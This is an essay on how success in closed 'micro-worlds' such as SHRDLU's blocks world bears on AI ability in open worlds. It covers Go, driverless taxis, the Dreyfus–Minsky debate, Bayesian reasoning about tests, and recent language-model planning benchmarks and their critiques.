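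A program can find a plan without examining every arrangement. It can put all the blocks on the table one at a time, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most 2*n* − 2 moves for *n* blocks, or 38 for twenty. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case as the number of blocks grows. This is still a problem of calculation, so more computing power or a better method can help, but neither can reveal a block that is missing from a robot's records.

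An open world can also be tiny. The formula still gives only 13 arrangements for three real blocks on a real table, but one block may be sticky, or a cat may jump onto the table. The simplicity of the task doesn't matter much either. Fetching a cup of tea is simple for a person but happens in an open world, while a board game with a hundred pages of rules can be closed.

Simulated worlds are often closed, because programmers have to write whatever is in them, but the thousands of human players in an online game adapt and invent tactics that its designers did not foresee. Engineers can also make part of the physical world nearly closed, for instance by fencing off a factory robot and delivering identical parts to it in the same positions. How familiar a world is does not show whether it is closed. People know their own kitchens far better than the rules of an unfamiliar card game, but only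 the card game has rules that specify everything that can happen.

### Three hard cases

The conditions come apart in Go, in computer-checked mathematics and in driverless taxis.

| Condition | SHRDLU | Go | Computer-checked mathematics | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of objects and properties | Yes | Yes | No, people can define new ones | No |
| Fixed actions with known effects | Yes | Yes | Yes, the rules of proof | Partly, since braking depends on the road |
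| Fixed vocabulary | Yes, until a person adds a word | Yes | No, definitions add new terms | No, signs and gestures vary |
| Input already in symbols | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known test of success | For commands | Yes | Yes, for a given formal statement | Partly |
| No other agents who adapt | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 361 points. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements, although the rules exclude most of them. Go is therefore far larger than the ten-block world, but its rules are just as closed, because even a surprising move by the opponent cannot add a new kind of stone.

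Even under fixed rules, it matters that an opponent can adapt. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that normally plays better than any human professional. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. Every position was legal, and KataGo's designers knew every rule. KataGo's long record of wins came against opponents who had not searched for that weakness.

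In mathematics, a proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from accepted rules. The rules are closed, and so is the test of success once someone has written the statement to be proved in formal language. The discoveries are not closed in the same way, because a proof may depend on a definition or construction that no one has thought of, and there is no limit to how many of these a mathematician can introduce. A computer could in principle generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one, but the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with length that this is useless for any proof of interesting length. The checker also cannot test whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

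Driverless taxis don't meet most of the conditions for a closed world. They work from cameras and other sensors, and they share the road with people who react to them. Companies limit the difficulty by running the cars only in approved operating areas, which they can map and test in advance, but they can't fix what a car will encounter there.

The evidence from inside these areas is strong. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

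Waymo did this analysis itself, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found lower crash rates. Comparing the rates with those of human drivers requires care, because companies must report incidents that a human driver would never report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the institute discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes. The institute could study Waymo because the company publishes its driverless mileage, unlike other major operators.

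These results show that a system can perform very well in an open world. They apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove, and the human benchmark comes from the same areas. They do not establish how the cars would do on a mountain road in snow.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. The California restriction applies only to freeways and will last until Waymo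 corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

Construction zones keep a freeway an open world, even though it looks more closed than a city street because it has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Any designer of driverless cars would list construction zones as something to handle, but listing them does not close the world, because their cones, barriers, temporary signs and workers' gestures vary without limit. Crash figures can miss failures in these zones, because a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody is still counted as driving safely.

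## The argument from a toy world to the open world

A prediction from one setting to another, such as from the streets of Phoenix to a snowy mountain road, depends on what produced the success in the first and whether it is still there in the second. For SHRDLU, the step from a table of toys to conversation in general needs four premises:

1. SHRDLU succeeds in its closed world.
2. It succeeds because of a certain mechanism, its way of combining grammar, word meanings and deduction.
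3. That mechanism does not depend on the features that make the world closed.
4. The open world differs from the closed one only in ways that the mechanism can handle.

Therefore SHRDLU, or a larger program built in the same way, will succeed in the open world.

Nobody at MIT stated the argument in this form, but the hopes of the early 1970s depended on something like it. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

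### What SHRDLU succeeded at

SHRDLU seems to have succeeded, since anyone could watch the blocks move, but it is harder to say what it succeeded at. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the human abilities they hoped to reproduce, a practice he called using "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott's advice, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding.

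One of McDermott's examples was GPS, short for "General Problem Solver", a puzzle-solving program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. McDermott thought the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less needless excitement.

A reader could recover the meaning of some words in SHRDLU, but not others, from how the program uses them. Suppose a programmer replaces "supports" with a meaningless symbol throughout. The procedures still use the symbol to decide which objects to move first and which facts a move will change, so a careful reader could work out that it stands for something like support. By contrast, when the person claims to own the blue pyramid, SHRDLU stores the statement and looks it up when asked what the person owns. No action of the robot depends on it, and the exchange would run the same way if the programmer had attached the word "like" to the symbol instead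 of "own".

Simon himself made this criticism of SHRDLU, in a passage that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). Simon argued that a program that understood owning could remember how it had acquired a box or check for a receipt, and would respond differently when asked to move someone else's box. Dreyfus objected even to the idea that SHRDLU understood a little. In his view, understanding belongs with asking, answering and knowing, and a program has not answered a question unless it knows that it has.

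The premise withstands these objections if it is limited to what SHRDLU did. SHRDLU found the objects that matched a description, moved them as instructed and correctly reported where they were and what had happened to them. Winograd himself put "understands" in quotation marks when he introduced the program. But a premise limited to these actions gives less support to the conclusion. Unlike "it understands English about blocks", it doesn't suggest an ability that could be applied to other subjects. The reasons for expecting success elsewhere then have to come from the other premises.

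### The program or the problem

In his 1973 chapter, Winograd warned that a program's output can be deceptive. "A program may succeed by carefully choosing the problem it will attack," he wrote, so that a simple, special-purpose solution is enough. He was referring to STUDENT and to ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. Does the remark also apply to SHRDLU?

STUDENT could treat each sentence as an equation because its users gave it only algebra problems. SHRDLU had no such shortcut, and the mechanism Winograd described did produce its conversation. Dreyfus, a critic of AI research, granted that SHRDLU no longer needed the kind of outside constraint STUDENT relied on. He wrote that if a major advance meant a program more general than earlier ones, SHRDLU was a major achievement.

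Parts of SHRDLU depended on its closed world. Winograd stated that the program did not have a model of language based on peculiarities of the robot's surroundings. This was true of the grammar, which could analyse a sentence about eggs and a cake. But SHRDLU rejected a wrong reading of "the blue pyramid on the block" because its records were complete. It could also accept the first reading that passed its checks, because few wrong readings made sense in a scene with so few objects. In a program that covered more subjects, more wrong readings would be plausible, and the program would need some way to choose between readings.

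The meanings of SHRDLU's words also depended on the closed world. As Simon pointed out, SHRDLU needed only to connect a phrase such as "pick up" with a procedure that Winograd had already stored. A program facing an unfamiliar subject would first have to create a representation of what it was told, and then create word meanings that fitted that representation.

SHRDLU succeeded by restricting its subject, whereas ELIZA and STUDENT succeeded by restricting the kind of understanding they attempted. SHRDLU's narrow subject let Winograd study how grammar, meaning and deduction work together, but it also meant that his results could not show how well the three would work together when the program's knowledge was incomplete.

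Researchers can sometimes work out how far a mechanism will extend beyond the cases they have tried. In 1968 Adolfo Guzman wrote SEE, a program that used eight types of corner to identify which regions in a line drawing of flat-sided solids belonged to the same object. It failed on drawings with shadows, and did poorly if an object had holes or the drawing had missing lines. David Waltz later added three more types of corner and a table of the few thousand ways different kinds of line can physically meet. A simple procedure that discarded impossible combinations could then identify a line as a shadow, a crack or the edge of an object.

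Dreyfus accepted this as a real generalisation, because the laws of geometry and optics restrict how lines can meet in any such drawing. The method relies on straight lines meeting at corners, so it should work on a new pile of bricks but is no use on a teacup. Anyone who understood the mechanism could have predicted both results without a test.

### Whether small worlds add up to a large one

Even a program that could cope with incomplete records would also need to know about everyday life. Minsky and Papert (1970) expected to supply this knowledge one subject at a time. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, they considered a children's story in which Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To understand her, a program has to know that she is criticising the ball to get a better trade, and that Bill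 may realise this. The knowledge they listed includes time, ownership, bargaining, pretending, anger and how people compare the value of food with the value of toys.

They wrote that the list seemed endless at first: "But it is not endless. It is only large." They expected new concepts to become gradually harder to think of and less important. They believed that fewer than a million statements could equip a powerful intelligence for the real world.

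Dreyfus called this belief totally unjustified. Minsky and Papert had themselves observed that a program could hardly grasp flattery without some idea of purposes and intentions. Dreyfus took this to show that flattery could not be a self-contained subject. The same is true of what he called sub-worlds, such as the theatre or business. People can follow what happens at a theatre because they already know about money, pretending and going out for the evening.

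Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, describe sub-worlds as local elaborations of the one commonsense world that everybody shares. The designers of a micro-world, by contrast, cut it off from that shared world. Winograd's blocks had positions, sizes and colours, whereas real toy blocks also belong to somebody, hurt when thrown and have to be put away before dinner. On this view, adding more micro-worlds would never produce the everyday world, because each would lack the background that makes a real sub-world intelligible.

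The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar case in a 1985 book, which The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) quotes at length. He imagined someone offering SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in SHRDLU's vocabulary, so the person defines it as a free exchange of property. SHRDLU then needs definitions of "free", "act" and "people" in turn. When the person gives up and says sorry, SHRDLU uses the word "sorry" in its reply that it doesn't have that word either.

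A child offered a water pistol in a trade might answer that they already have one but would give two blocks and a pyramid for a frog. That answer depends on knowing, among other things, that a second water pistol is worth less than the first. Haugeland argued that any boundary drawn around trading in advance would be arbitrary, because almost anything might affect whether a trade is good. He concluded that a micro-world removed the central problems of AI instead of simplifying them. He wrote that the blocks world resembled a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". But he credited Winograd and his colleagues with the important discovery that the world does not divide into independent fragments.

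In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) attributed the optimism more generally to what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the "first step fallacy", the belief that early success in a limited task shows that a project will eventually succeed. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on.

Success at a first step can still be good evidence of later success if the later steps are of the same kind. A program that rearranges ten blocks by first unstacking them all can do the same with a thousand, because the method doesn't depend on the number of blocks. The fallacy is to assume without reason that the remaining steps are similar. The step from moving blocks to trading them was of a different kind, because it required knowledge that SHRDLU had no way to represent.

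In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, written in 1968, before SHRDLU was finished, Papert accused Dreyfus of the fallacy of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. His objection is a fair warning against concluding too much from the failure of one approach. But later attempts to write down common sense by hand went largely as Dreyfus had predicted.

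Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, used a version of Charniak's story about an unwanted birthday present in which the present is a kite. A program might need the rule that people do not want a second of something they already have. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

In 2026 a blogger at The Universe of Discourse asked Claude, a language model developed by Anthropic, to pretend it was operating a blocks world, then made it Haugeland's offer of a squirt gun. Claude replied that it had no real way to accept the gun, but offered to add a red block to the scene anyway. The blogger then proposed designating the gun as Claude's. Claude agreed and said it might use the gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids.

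This is one short conversation, but it contains the kind of response that Haugeland wanted. Claude's success also fits his claim about fragments, because its developers trained it on text about a vast range of subjects at once rather than joining micro-worlds together. That success counts against Dreyfus's 2012 remark that there was no reason to think AI was even possible, but not against his objection to building the everyday world out of micro-worlds.

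### The comparison with physics

In their 1970 proposal, Minsky and Papert define a micro-world as a highly schematic model of a "fairyland", so simplified that almost every statement about it "would be literally false if asserted about the real world". They defend such models by pointing to how engineers work.

In an example from Minsky and Papert, an engineer studying a mechanical system first assumes that its parts are perfectly rigid and there is no friction. The equations then give the system infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency. The engineer recognises this absurd result as a sign that the real system has a resonance near that frequency. A second model, which includes damping, gives two finite resonances close together. The engineer knows that this model is probably wrong at distant frequencies and uses it only near the resonance. Minsky and Papert wanted programs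 to have a collection of such models and a way to choose when to use each one.

A standard textbook case shows what makes this legitimate. In a simple model of friction, a block sliding down a slope accelerates at

> *a* = *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), *θ* is the angle of the slope and *μ* measures the friction. On a frictionless slope *μ* is zero, and at 30 degrees the block accelerates at 4.9 m/s². If *μ* is 0.01, the answer falls only to about 4.8, and if *μ* is 0.1, it falls to about 4.05. Once *μ* passes roughly 0.58, a block placed on the slope does not slide at all.

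Physicists can reason from a frictionless slope to a real one because they know they have left out friction and can measure it. The formula for friction gives the size of the error and shows when the frictionless model becomes useless.

Omitting something small can have a large effect, even in physics. In the eighteenth century Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed that a body moving steadily through a fluid with no internal friction would meet no drag. Air has very little internal friction, yet cyclists riding into a wind feel considerable drag. Physicists had to learn from experiments when ignoring internal friction would give wrong answers.

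AI researchers in 1970 had no comparable way to correct their results. Nobody could measure how much a real table differed from Winograd's, or calculate how often SHRDLU would fail if one object in ten were missing from its records. Even adding a toy bridge would have required extensive changes to the program.

Dreyfus explained the difference by pointing out that simple and complex physical systems presumably follow the same laws and consist of the same basic elements. Minsky and Papert conjectured that everyday knowledge also had a set of "structural primitives", and Winograd wrote of seeking its "atoms" and "particles", but they had not found any. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that there might be none. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how typical cases behave without any underlying theory.

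The comparison with physics is a good defence of micro-worlds as a research method. Simplifying a problem can reveal how parts of a program interact, as it did for Winograd. Predicting the real case from the simplified one also requires knowing how to correct for what was left out. Waltz had this knowledge for drawings of flat-sided solids, from geometry and optics, but nobody had it for conversation.

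### How much a passed test should change an estimate

A success can be weak evidence for general ability even if the test was fair and the result was real. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has general competence and a 90% chance that it works only in the domain it was built for. A general system would pass a certain closed test with probability 0.9, and a domain-specific system would pass it with probability 0.8. These numbers are only illustrative. If the system passes, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that it is general:

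> (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 0.11.

The estimate has barely moved, because a domain-specific system would probably have passed too. Now suppose that the same system is tested in a domain its designers had not prepared it for. A general system would pass with probability 0.8 and a domain-specific one with probability 0.05. If it passes again, the probability becomes

> (0.111 × 0.8) / (0.111 × 0.8 + 0.889 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

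The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The observer starts at 1 to 9 in favour of general competence. Passing the closed test multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which makes them 1 to 8. Passing in the unseen domain multiplies them by 0.8/0.05, or 16, which makes them 2 to 1. The second test is more informative, even though the general system is less likely to pass it than the first, because a domain-specific system would rarely pass it.

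A more sceptical observer who started at 1% would reach only about 15% after both tests. The two observers would still agree that the second result was much stronger evidence than the first.

The benefit disappears if the designers had prepared the system for the second domain. A domain-specific system might then pass with probability 0.8, the same as a general one, and the result would leave the estimate at 0.11.

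Repeating the closed test adds little evidence that a program could handle another subject either, because the responses are not independent. A domain-specific program that can handle the first twenty sentences about blocks will probably handle the next twenty as well. SHRDLU's published conversation has 44 inputs. Treating each correct response as an independent test that multiplies the odds of general competence by 1.125 would wrongly raise its probability from 0.1 to about 0.95. Winograd had also worked through the conversation in preparation, which made success likely whether or not the program had any wider ability.

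### Existence, mechanism and general ability

An existence claim states that a system did something, or can do it, at least once under stated conditions, so one success is enough to establish it. SHRDLU showed that a single program could combine grammar, meaning and deduction to hold a connected conversation about a small scene. Such a result can be important because it refutes the claim that the task is impossible.

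Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, give another example, a program Thomas Evans wrote in 1964 to solve the geometric analogy puzzles in intelligence tests. In each puzzle, the task is to choose the figure that relates to a third figure as the second relates to the first. The program described the figures, worked out how the first description had to change to give the second, and looked for the answer that fitted the same change. It performed about as well as fifteen-year-olds, which surprised many people who had assumed that such a simple scheme could not come close to human performance.

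A claim about mechanism goes further because it states what produced the success. Evans's program showed that comparing descriptions was enough to solve these puzzles, but people may solve them differently. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the program's success proved nothing, strictly speaking, about human intelligence, but they valued the program as a working model that psychologists could take seriously. Different mechanisms can give the same answers, so researchers have to look inside a system or change parts of it to test a claim about its mechanism.

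A general claim about a system is that it does something reliably across a range of conditions, including untested ones. In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, the philosopher Putnam recalls an exchange about an early program that answered questions about a children's story. A famous AI researcher had failed to mention that the program had to be revised for each new story. The program supported the existence claim that a program could answer questions about that story, but it was not a program for understanding children's stories.

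A result from a closed world can fully support a general claim about that world. DENDRAL, a Stanford program, inferred the structure of chemicals from mass spectrometry data and competed with human experts. Dreyfus readily accepted its success and attributed it to the program's narrow domain. Chemists who wanted help with that task did not need the program to understand anything else.

Failure in a toy world can be more informative than success. If a program cannot discuss eight toys on a table, anyone who claims that it can discuss any physical scene has to explain the failure. If the system in the Bayesian example fails the first closed test, the probability that it is general falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. The probability would fall further if a general system were almost certain to pass.

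The test may have missed an ability the system had. SHRDLU could not say whether one pyramid can support another, but it found out when a person told it to try.

People can also draw too wide a conclusion from a real failure. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to classify patterns. In 1969 Minsky and Papert objected that these machines worked well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the tasks got harder. Critics later made much the same objection to micro-worlds. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer would need an impractically large number of components to tell whether the number of dots in a picture was odd or even.

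Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer perceptrons was correct, but it did not apply to networks with more layers. They suggested that adding layers would be sterile, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that almost everyone in AI considered the matter settled. Rosenblatt lost his funding. In the 1980s researchers returned to networks with several layers and found that they could learn what a single layer could not.

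## A narrow system and a narrow test: language models in the blocks world

Today's language models descend from those many-layered networks. Developers train them on an enormous range of text before anyone tests them in the blocks world. SHRDLU was a narrow system, because Winograd built it for the world in which he tested it. A frontier model is a broad system given a narrow test, which changes what success in the blocks world shows about capability in the open world.

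The third premise, that the mechanism does not depend on the features that make the world closed, gains the most support. SHRDLU's procedures assumed that every object had a single support and that the records were complete. Nobody wrote these assumptions into a language model, which can discuss blocks in one sentence and lollipops in the next. The fourth premise, that the mechanism can handle whatever else the open world contains, also gains some support, because text about everyday life contains much of the knowledge that SHRDLU lacked.

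But the second premise, which says what the mechanism is, is harder to establish for a language model. Anyone who read SHRDLU's code could find out why it put down the green pyramid. A language model's success with blocks might come from a general method of planning, from the many blocks-world examples in its training text, or from the ordinary meanings of words like "on" and "under". Researchers mostly have to tell these apart by changing the test and seeing how the score changes.

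In the earlier Bayesian example, the observer initially gave the system a 10% chance of being general. Broad training justifies a higher starting figure, but it does not make a pass in the blocks world stronger evidence, because a model that had merely absorbed a lot of material about blocks would also pass.

### SHRDLU's own dialogue

In *SHRDLU*, Christopher Hesse (2025) gave three OpenAI models the inputs from Winograd's published conversation. Each model could move the hand, grasp and let go, as SHRDLU could. GPT-5 Pro scored 38 out of 41 points, GPT-5.1 scored 32, and GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, scored 13.

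Hesse also scored two versions of the original SHRDLU. A scripted replay of the old demonstration, with recorded replies and movements, got 40. The surviving source code, which students had translated into a newer dialect of its programming language, got only 13. The lower score is a poor guide to how well SHRDLU worked in 1970, because the surviving code reproduces only part of the demonstration.

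GPT-5 Pro took nearly five and a half hours to run and cost about $95. If each request was worth one point, it averaged about eight minutes per request, far longer than SHRDLU took on its PDP-10.

Hesse ran each system only once and calls the scoring "a bit ad-hoc". If a model puts a block in a different place early on, later questions have different correct answers, so the runs are hard to compare. The models received the scene as data naming each object, not as a picture, so their input was already in symbols, like SHRDLU's. The conversation is on Winograd's website, so it may have been in the models' training data.

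The trial supports the claim that at least one model can hold most of SHRDLU's conversation without having been programmed for blocks. But GPT-5 nano's low score shows that a general-purpose language model can still do badly in a world of only eight toys and a box.

### Planning with the names removed

Researchers have tested language models in the blocks world more often on planning than on conversation. PlanBench, by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, is a standard set of tests. Its main blocks-world set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). The model reads the rules for picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking blocks, along with a starting arrangement and a goal, and has to write a complete plan.

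PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the blocks world that replaces the names of the actions and relations with uninformative ones. The rule that a hand can pick up a clear block might become "action *a7* applies to anything with property *p3*." In effect, this applies McDermott's advice about wishful mnemonics to a test.

The disguised rules still contain everything needed to find a plan, and a classical planner, which searches for plans using formal rules, does equally well with either version. If a language model does much worse on the disguised problems, it must have been getting help from the familiar words. It would not have that help with a subject whose rules were new to it. A drop is therefore evidence against general planning ability, but a small drop is weak evidence because people also find meaningless names harder to keep track of.

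Early language models did badly on both versions, and Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such models could not work out how actions change a situation. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, and used a separate program to check every plan. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's blocks-world plans need at most 16. For the disguised versions, they replaced all the names with random strings.

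| Solver | All 360 tasks, plain | All 360 tasks, disguised | 45 Blocksworld tasks, plain | 45 Blocksworld tasks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

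Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the plain tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. When the tasks were disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the disguised blocks tasks than on the plain ones, but a difference of a few tasks out of 45 means little.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so it could have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. But in Corrêa and colleagues' results, the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in those domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134), so recognition doesn't explain why its score held up so well.

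PlanBench is now too easy for some models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse unless it used the paper's system of agents.

Names still affect performance, too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the relations in blocks-world problems a few at a time. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when all of them had changed, although the shortest plans were the same. The model always attempted an answer, but as more names changed, it more often wrote actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point.

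A group at Google DeepMind varied the structure of the problems as well as the wording. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig certain "goal blocks" out of different towers and stack them in a given order. Every block on top of a goal block takes two actions to remove, and every goal block except the bottom one takes two actions to stack, so the shortest plan has

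> 2 × (blocks to remove) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

actions. With three goal blocks that have five, three and two blocks on top of them, this makes 2 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 24.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, an established classical planner, had difficulty at about 25. When the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a network of points, the model still solved large ones, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150.

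This is impressive, but the formula also shows why the tasks suit a language model. A solver that knows the method only needs to keep track of a long list of blocks, while a general planner has to search for a plan. In a variant with two goal blocks in each tower, a solver can no longer treat the towers so simply. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved in the fewest possible actions fell from 21% to 10%.

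Together, these tests give the second premise much better support than it had in 2023. The best models can plan from unfamiliar rules when given all of them. The tests cannot show what a model would do if a rule were missing, because all of them use closed worlds.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Other researchers have argued that failure in a closed world shows a general limitation. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Such models write out long working before they answer.

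Apple's researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was a blocks world. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of counters. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

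On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which was about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity. The AI critic Gary Marcus welcomed the result in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

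The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written largely with the model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Apple had also allowed answers of at most 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Listing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 82,000 tokens, at about ten per move. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and several models nearly always got it right.

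The Decoder reported that Lawsen later said the reply was meant as a joke and contained mistakes. But its point about River Crossing was correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. Shojaee and colleagues argue there that output limits cannot explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. They also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

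Lawrence Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and found a simple reason for the shrinking effort. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution was too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working it out. Chan also objected to inferring fundamental limits from failures on toy problems. Chan could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead, as the models did.

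In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. When they restricted River Crossing to solvable puzzles, the model easily handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed. Apple's result was therefore partly due to a faulty test, but some of it held up.

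A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Suppose it gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of the other moves. It then solves the *n*-disk puzzle in the fewest moves with probability

> *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

If *p* is 0.99, the model succeeds 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten, even though its accuracy on each move is the same. Raising *p* to 0.999 would increase its success rate with eight disks to 77%.

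Real errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits poorly. They proposed that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of its text add up until the model gives a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the rate of this noise and one for the number of plausible wrong answers. In about 200,000 trials on eight tasks, the formula matched the accuracy of three models well in most cases but failed completely in one.

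If they are right, Apple measured how reliably models carry out long, repetitive procedures. That matters to anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised for hours, but it is a narrower finding than a failure to reason. One possible remedy is to catch errors before they accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

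Individual models still fail on puzzles that are large or hard enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. They again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percentage points, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. They interpret abrupt failure as a sign of superficial pattern-matching. The calculation above gives reason to doubt that interpretation, though the lack of carry-over is harder to explain in other ways.

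Such limits can change quickly. In April 2026, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 hard puzzles from every benchmark in the study and solved none. These zeros did not reflect a fundamental limit. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 tried 50 puzzles of each kind and solved 54% of the extreme Sudokus, 26% of the hard mazes and all of the hard "Snowflake" puzzles. It failed 23 Sudokus, 14 of them because it reached the output limit, a problem that had also complicated Apple's results a year earlier.

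### Do scores on different tests rise together?

The best case for generalising from narrow tests rests on correlations between them. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on very different ones, a model's score on one helps predict its scores on the rest. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a common factor, *g*, for general intelligence.

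To measure such a factor, researchers calculate how much of the variation in all the scores a single underlying quantity could account for. If *k* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, the share is

> (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five perfectly correlated ones would give 100%. For human mental tests, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

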